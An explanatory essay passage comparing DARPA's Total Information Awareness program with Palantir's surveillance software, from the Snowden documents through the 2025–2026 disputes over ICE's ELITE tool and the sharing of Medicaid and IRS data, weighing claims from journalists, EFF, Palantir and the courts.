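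### The Snowden documents

In 2017, documents from the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden showed Palantir's software working with data from mass surveillance. Most of the documents came from GCHQ, Britain's counterpart to the NSA. The Intercept's *How Peter Thiel’s Palantir Helped the NSA Spy on the Whole World* reported that GCHQ staff saw a Palantir demonstration at a conference in 2008 and called the software "extremely sophisticated and mature". They also recorded that Palantir claimed significant involvement with American intelligence agencies, "although none yet at NSA".

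That remark is evidence against the idea that Palantir housed TIA. The surviving TIA work had moved to a research unit at NSA headquarters about five years earlier. If Palantir had been continuing that work, it would probably have been involved with the NSA in some way by 2008.

Within two years, at least three of the five members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance were using Palantir. Britain's GCHQ had reviewed 14 systems, including one from Lockheed Martin, before choosing it. Software called XKEYSCORE Helper let analysts import results into Palantir from XKEYSCORE, the NSA's system for searching intercepted internet traffic. For example, an analyst could use XKEYSCORE to find every internet address in two cities that had visited a certain website, then map the results in Palantir and look for connections. A British analyst reported that using Palantir rather than XKEYSCORE alone cut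 the initial work on three days of activity by at least half.

In *Palantir's Surveillance Service for Law Enforcement* (2019), the security expert Bruce Schneier described Gotham as apparently "a commercial version of the NSA's XKEYSCORE". The documents suggest that the two did different jobs, with XKEYSCORE searching the intercepted traffic and Palantir helping analysts interpret the results. Together they came closer to the original plan for TIA than Gotham did alone, because they combined a large store of private communications with tools for data integration and link analysis. But the NSA and its allies, not Palantir, had collected the communications.

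The evidence of Palantir use is also stronger for GCHQ than for the NSA. The Intercept had nearly all of a Palantir import tool that GCHQ used, as well as a British guide to XKEYSCORE Helper. For the NSA's own use, it relied mainly on references to Palantir programs in files from an internal encyclopedia, and it did not have the linked pages.

### Doubts about its power

Harris reported in Washingtonian that by 2012 some current and former officials were complaining that Palantir's software struggled with extremely large databases and needed a lot of preparation before it could use a customer's information. Eight years later, Weinberger made a similar criticism in an article quoted in MetaFilter's *Rooms Full of People* (2020), writing that the product "still appears to take a lot of manual labor to make it work".

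DARPA wanted TIA to search databases of almost any size and to give warnings within an hour of a triggering event. Software that struggled with very large databases and depended on people to prepare the data, as these complaints described, could not have done that.

Other users were enthusiastic. After a drug cartel murdered an American agent in Mexico in 2011, investigators used Palantir to connect cartel members in days, which officials said would otherwise have taken months. *Trump, Palantir, and the Battle to Clean Up a Huge Army Procurement* (Brill, 2017) reports that Marines gave the software excellent reviews in an internal Pentagon survey. The Army's own system, which had cost nearly $6 billion, was so clumsy that troops often left it unplugged. Both the praise and the complaints could be right, since Palantir could be very good at helping people investigate known enemies and still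 be poor at finding unknown ones among millions of records.

### Harris, Scheer and Webb

Harris's 2012 claim that Palantir's approach resembled Poindexter's is the best supported. He was comparing TIA with the method Palantir took from PayPal, and the police guide and the Snowden documents both show investigators and analysts using the software that way. He didn't claim that the two programs were the same, and his reporting on the software's limits helps explain why they weren't.

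Scheer argued in 2015 that private companies had become a way to pursue TIA's aims out of public view. The New Orleans case partly supports his argument. Palantir donated its software to the city, so the agreement never went through public procurement, and key council members learned of it from a reporter. Los Angeles police got Palantir through a private foundation. Stanley notes that the New Orleans program wasn't strictly secret, since he had heard a conference talk about it, but elected officials can't oversee a program they don't know about.

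Scheer had much less evidence for calling Palantir a "monstrous government snoop". He relied on an ACLU statement that began by admitting "we don't know the degree of entanglement" between the company and the agencies. The Snowden documents later supplied some of the missing evidence, but they concern foreign-intelligence agencies and don't show Palantir screening the American population for plots.

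The journalist Whitney Webb makes the boldest claim. In an interview with Hedges (2025), *The Rise of the Thielverse and the Construction of the Surveillance State*, she said that Palantir's founders approached Poindexter through Richard Perle and that "they hatched this plan to privatize this program". She argued that moving it into a company made the public outrage fade. Neuburger quotes Webb on Palantir's creation and calls her words "assertions, not proof, but intriguing".

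Webb says that Alan Wade, then the CIA's chief information officer, was one of TIA's top allies and helped decide that In-Q-Tel would fund Palantir, but she cites no document for this. If she is right, the two projects shared an influential supporter, which would strengthen the case that TIA influenced Palantir. Such shared support would not be surprising, however, because the CIA was one of nine organizations that DARPA listed as taking part in TIA's test network, and an official who liked one tool for combining intelligence might well have liked another.

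Webb also says the CIA was Palantir's only client for about its first six years, which conflicts with Weinberger's report that the Naval Postgraduate School was leasing the software in 2006. In the same interview, Webb says Palantir's algorithm began as PayPal's anti-fraud software. If so, Palantir did not get its core technology from TIA, and a plan to privatize TIA would have had to involve something else, such as TIA's staff, contracts or designs, but Webb does not identify any that moved to Palantir.

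## The comparison in the dispute over federal data, 2025–2026

In 2025 critics began to compare TIA with a federal plan to share and consolidate government data, on which Palantir was a contractor. *Executive Order 14243*, which President Trump signed on March 20, 2025, required agency heads to eliminate "information silos". To help find waste, fraud and abuse, they had to give designated officials "full and prompt access" to all unclassified agency records and let agencies share and consolidate them. The order also required that the federal government have "unfettered access" to data from state programs that receive federal money, including data held by third parties.

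The order does not mention Palantir or immigration. Its main instructions apply only "to the maximum extent consistent with law", and EFF pointed out that an executive order cannot override privacy laws passed by Congress. But the order also gave agencies 30 days to rescind or change any of their own guidance that hindered data sharing, so it could remove many lesser barriers without changing a statute.

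On May 30, 2025, the New York Times reported that Palantir would play a central role in the data-sharing plan. According to The Intercept, the newspaper said this raised questions over whether Trump "might compile a master list of personal information on Americans".

*This Is Palantir’s Justification for Building ICE’s Master Database*, an April 2025 article from the technology news site 404 Media, summarizes firmer claims that other outlets had already made about a database of immigrants. WIRED had reported that the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Trump's cost-cutting group, was building a master database to track immigrants, probably on Palantir software. CNN then reported that Palantir was involved. Representative Gerry Connolly said a whistleblower had told lawmakers that the database would use records from the Social Security Administration, the tax authorities and the health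 department. Those agencies hold records on most Americans, but a system that uses their data to find immigrants differs from a master list of everyone.

### Wyden's letter and Cohn's op-ed

In June 2025 ten Democrats in Congress wrote to Karp about reports that Palantir was helping the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) build a searchable "mega-database". The signers included Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Senator Wyden, whose 2003 amendment had restricted TIA. They argued that such a database would probably break the tax code's confidentiality rules and the Privacy Act of 1974, which limits how agencies combine and share records about individuals (Office of Senator Edward Markey, *Right-Wing Aligned Tech Company Is Assisting Trump in Likely Mass Violations*, 2025). Both laws also apply to contractors.

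The signers were less careful than the Times about what had happened. They called the database an "unprecedented possibility" in one passage, but wrote in another that hiring Palantir to help establish it "blatantly violates" the Privacy Act. More usefully, they asked Karp to list every federal contract, and to say whether Palantir had sought assurances that its staff would not be held responsible for breaking the law and which requests from the administration it had refused.

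Wyden had much more leverage in 2003, when his amendment threatened TIA's funding. No Republicans signed the 2025 letter, and its signers could only ask for answers.

Cindy Cohn, EFF's executive director, explicitly compared the administration's plan to TIA in an August 2025 op-ed in the Mercury News. EFF later quoted her as calling the plan "a throwback to the rightly mocked 'Total Information Awareness' plans". She added that those plans had been stopped "at least publicly". Cohn was comparing two government plans to combine records, so her argument doesn't depend on Palantir's origins or on which company won the contracts.

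### ELITE

The best-documented example of Palantir helping to combine federal records is a tool for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that arrests and deports immigrants. Palantir has worked for ICE since 2010, mostly on criminal investigations. Fortune (2026) reported that in 2025 the company took on a $30 million contract, running through 2027, to design a platform called ImmigrationOS.

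An internal Palantir document that 404 Media published in April 2025 describes how the work began. In a three-week trial, engineers built software to help agents locate people with a final order of removal and learn about their criminal records. ICE then paid for about six months of broader prototypes, meant to produce enforcement leads, track people who left the country voluntarily, and plan the logistics of deportation. Palantir told its staff that it could not address many of the risks and that "there will be failures in the removal operations process".

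404 Media's *‘ELITE’* revealed the tool to the public in January 2026. The name stands for Enhanced Leads Identification & Targeting for Enforcement. ELITE maps potential deportation targets, opens a dossier on each person and gives a "confidence score" for the person's current address. Some of the addresses come from the Department of Health and Human Services, which oversees Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes. 404 Media also found that ELITE, which ICE uses to choose neighborhoods, is connected to CLEAR, a commercial Thomson Reuters database, so it combines government records with at least one private source.

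An ICE deportation officer testified that ELITE is "basically a map of the United States", rather like Google Maps, according to the court transcript in 404 Media's *Immigrant Rights Lawyers File Lawsuit Over Palantir’s ELITE*. The officer said agents would go to a place with a dense cluster of pins and skip a house with one pin and perhaps a 10 percent chance that the person lived there.

Leads that are too weak to use individually can still direct a raid. Suppose a map shows 20 pins at an apartment complex, each with a 10 percent chance of being right. Agents could expect to find only two of the 20 people, but if the errors were independent, they would have an 88 percent chance of finding at least one. They would also run into many residents who had never been on the map.

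The officer was testifying in a case brought by a woman whom ICE had arrested without a warrant in Woodburn, Oregon, on October 30, 2025. Biometric Update's *ICE surveillance app comes under scrutiny in Oregon court fight* describes the opinion that Judge Mustafa Kasubhai issued on February 27, 2026. ELITE showed people with an "immigration nexus", which could mean little more than past contact with the immigration authorities, and even naturalized citizens could have one. The judge also cited testimony that the leads were, "generally speaking", "not accurate", and wrote that officers had been "casting dragnets" over towns where they believed farmworkers lived.

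The evidence that ELITE led to this arrest is weaker. Agents went to an apartment complex on "intelligence" from their Portland office, read out license plates at random for a colleague to check, and followed a van because its registered owner was on a target list. They had not confirmed who was driving. A separate facial-recognition app, Mobile Fortify, then gave them only a possible match for the woman they had stopped.

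Kasubhai barred ICE from making warrantless immigration arrests in Oregon unless the agent first had probable cause to think the person would escape before the agent could get a warrant. The order, summarized in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *M-J-M-A v. Wamsley*, does not restrict ICE's use of ELITE. ICE appealed in April 2026. Kasubhai later certified two classes of people whom ICE had arrested or might arrest, and ICE appealed that decision too, according to Public Citizen, which is helping to represent the plaintiffs.

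Palantir describes a much narrower tool. Courtney Bowman, who heads its privacy and civil-liberties engineering, wrote in March 2026 that ELITE was for finding "the likely addresses of specific individuals", such as people with final removal orders or serious criminal charges. By this account, the tool was not for finding places where many potential detainees might live. The data also included court-ordered stays and legal statuses that would prevent removal, which could protect some people from wrongful arrest.

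However, an instruction in the user guide that 404 Media obtained, and later published in *Here is the User Guide for ELITE*, is hard to reconcile with Bowman's account. As EFF noted, agents on "Special Operations" are told to turn off the filters and "display all targets within a Special Operations dataset". Such a dataset might itself be a short list, but the instruction suggests that ICE planned for the broader use and that the officers in Oregon had not simply worked around the intended one.

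Other evidence points to broad use. 404 Media's *ICE Agents Have List of 20 Million People on Their iPhones* reports that a senior ICE official told a 2026 trade show that Palantir's systems effectively made a list of that size available on agency phones. That is nearly 16 times the 1.28 million people whose addresses ICE sought from the IRS. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), ICE's parent, nevertheless classed ELITE as not "high-impact" in its inventory of AI systems. Tech Policy Press quotes its reason, that the outputs are not "a principal basis for decisions or actions" with significant effects on individuals. But according to the Oregon testimony, the map helped agents decide where to look, which put people who lived there at greater risk even if, as DHS could argue, agents still decide whom to arrest.

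Much about these systems is still secret. Just Futures Law, an immigrant-rights group, has sued ICE and DHS to obtain the contracts, the ImmigrationOS training material and the agencies' correspondence with Palantir and DOGE.

### Palantir's defense

Karp's first replies were short and angry. In June 2025 he told CNBC that the Times report was "ridiculous" and that anyone wanting to spy on people unlawfully would choose Palantir last. In September he told the *All-In* podcast that, because of its safeguards, Palantir had never managed to sell its software to the NSA or the FBI. He also said the company was not surveilling "U.S. citizens".

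The Intercept contrasted the remark about the NSA with the Snowden documents. It added that BuzzFeed News had reported in 2017, citing an internal presentation by Karp, that Palantir's working relationship with the NSA had ended two years earlier. Karp's remark was at best misleading, since that report implies that Palantir had worked with the NSA, though he might have meant that the agency never made a large purchase.

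Palantir (2026) gave a much fuller defense in a March 6 letter to EFF signed by Bowman. She wrote that the company was "not working on any master database project to unify databases across federal departments" and that no customer had asked it to consider a "master list" for surveillance of citizens. An immigration officer had appeared to threaten someone with a database of protesters, and Bowman denied that the company had any part in one.

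Bowman's second argument was that each customer's installation of the software is "legally, technically, and operationally distinct", so several agencies can have Palantir contracts without being able to see each other's records. This is a good answer to critics who treat a list of contracts as proof of a single database. It is less reassuring about ICE, because Bowman also wrote that Palantir helps the agency bring in data that other departments share with it. Once health department records are in ICE's installation, keeping the health department's own installation separate no longer protects them.

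She also wrote that agencies share data under written agreements and the Privacy Act, and that Palantir's platforms keep an "indelible audit log" of every interaction from the moment data enters them. She acknowledged that "there is always the risk of misuse" and said the logs help investigators find it.

### The "red herring", again

EFF replied that Palantir's denial of a master database was a "red herring". It was concerned that ICE could query many databases "through a unified interface", and said that for an agent, the distinction between this and a single database "can be a distinction without a difference". It also complained that Palantir had not identified a lawful basis for using Medicaid data in this way, or said what reports of misuse it had received and what it had changed in response. EFF argued that logs protect people only if somebody acts on what they record, and that authoritarian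 governments have often kept careful records of their own abuses.

EFF also said it had "never claimed that Palantir is building a single centralized database". In 2025 it had written that the administration wanted to consolidate the government's information into "a single searchable, or perhaps AI-queryable, super database" and had contracted Palantir to fuse data from several agencies. EFF's denial is accurate on a careful reading, because it attributed the super database to the administration, but a reader could easily have concluded that Palantir was building it.

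The two sides were repeating an argument from 2003, when DARPA denied that TIA would create a centralized database. EFF dismissed the denial with the same phrase, "red herring", because Genisys would make scattered databases behave like one.

| | 2003 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The denial | DARPA was not creating a centralized database | Palantir is not building a master database across departments |
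| The reply | Linked databases would work as one "virtual" database | One interface to many databases can have the same effect |
| Promised safeguards | Research on access controls, audit trails and anonymization | Separate installations, sharing agreements and audit logs |
| State of the system | A prototype with no results from searching transactions | A tool that agents use to plan arrests |

EFF made the stronger argument both times, because the number of databases is a poor measure of how much an authorized user can learn about a person. It is more useful to ask which records the user can search together, for what purpose, and who checks the searches.

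DARPA's design was more protective than ICE's practice in one respect, because DARPA planned to leave records where they were, while ICE received copies of other agencies' files. Two sets of court cases have shown how hard it is to keep such copies within legal limits.

### Medicaid and tax records in court

More than 20 Democratic state attorneys general sued in 2025 to stop the agency that runs Medicaid from sharing its data with ICE. In December Judge Vince Chhabria allowed ICE to receive some details from those states, such as home addresses and dates of birth, but only for immigrants without lawful status. In January 2026 the Medicaid agency exceeded that limit by sending ICE a file on refugees in Minnesota that included US citizens, and another with data on millions of people, many in the country legally.

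ICE then passed the larger file to Palantir, according to court filings described in LAist's *ICE shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir* (2026), an NPR report. Chhabria paused the sharing in late May, after the government admitted the January errors, and ICE was supposed to delete the data. In July the government disclosed that the Medicaid agency had mistakenly sent ICE the same file again. ICE deleted the new copy, then searched more widely a day later and found that half a dozen users still had the January version. An ICE official told the court that it was technically difficult to promise that no other copies existed.

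Palantir said that it had purged the data on the government's instructions. It added that its employees see a customer's dataset "solely to help integrate and analyze that data" and do not store it or use it for the company's own purposes. Nothing in the filings as NPR describes them shows that Palantir did otherwise. But when the states asked how officials had made sure that contractors deleted the file, the states were told that ICE had shared it in a Microsoft Teams chat and that it was gone from the chat. Palantir's audit log starts when data enters its platform, so it could not have recorded who downloaded a file from a chat.

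The episode also weakens the argument that legal limits on sharing are enough. Such limits exist, as Palantir says, but the agencies broke them and the company still received the data. The government has asked Chhabria to let ICE have data on a broader group of noncitizens. Law360's *Calif. Judge Seeks Clearer Limits On ICE Use Of Medicaid Data* reports that he ordered the states and the administration to agree on the scope of his injunction because he was unsure how it applied to people who were brought to the country as children and have temporary protection from deportation.

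The tax case produced a clearer defeat for the government. In July 2025 the IRS began processing ICE's requests for the last known addresses of up to 1.28 million people. The law required ICE to supply an address for each person first, but the IRS accepted any five- or nine-digit number in the address field, even if it was not a real ZIP code. Raymond (2026), in *IRS under Trump unlawfully shared taxpayer info with immigration authorities, court rules*, reported for Reuters that the IRS had released 47,289 records, just under 4 percent of the number requested, before a judge blocked the practice in November.

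A federal appeals court upheld that decision on September 8, 2026. The three judges were unanimous, according to *Appeals Court Upholds Block on IRS-ICE Taxpayer Data Sharing Agreement* (Bramwell, 2026). Judge Cornelia Pillard wrote that the procedure "automates the review of millions of records without any individual review". She called the administration's complaint that the ruling hindered law enforcement "a gripe with Congress, not the court". Raymond does not report that Palantir had any part in these transfers, so the ruling counts against the government's plan to pool records rather than against the company's software.

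### Where the parallel fails

TIA was a research program aimed mainly at foreign terrorists, and its developers never got as far as searching Americans' purchases and travel for signs of a plot. Agents use ELITE and have made arrests with its help. An error in TIA's pattern searches would have been a poor test result, but a wrong address or outdated immigration status in ELITE may lead agents to the door of someone they have no reason to arrest.

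The searches also differ. DARPA wanted to infer hidden intentions from patterns of ordinary transactions. ELITE sorts people by recorded facts such as immigration history, criminal record and probable address, which is a much easier technical problem. As with pattern-based search, though, agents can start without a particular suspect in mind, in this case by choosing an area of the map.

TIA's planners also hoped to access records held by private companies. The 2025 order mainly concerns records that people gave the government because they had to or because they needed a benefit. EFF objects that once the data is pooled, officials use it for purposes unrelated to why they collected it, and that people who fear this will stop seeking help. That concern applies more directly to Medicaid files than to most of what TIA planned to search.

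In 2003 Congress cut off TIA's funding before the system could search private transactions. The limits on data sharing in 2025 and 2026 have come from judges applying older laws to one agreement at a time, after agencies had begun sending the records.
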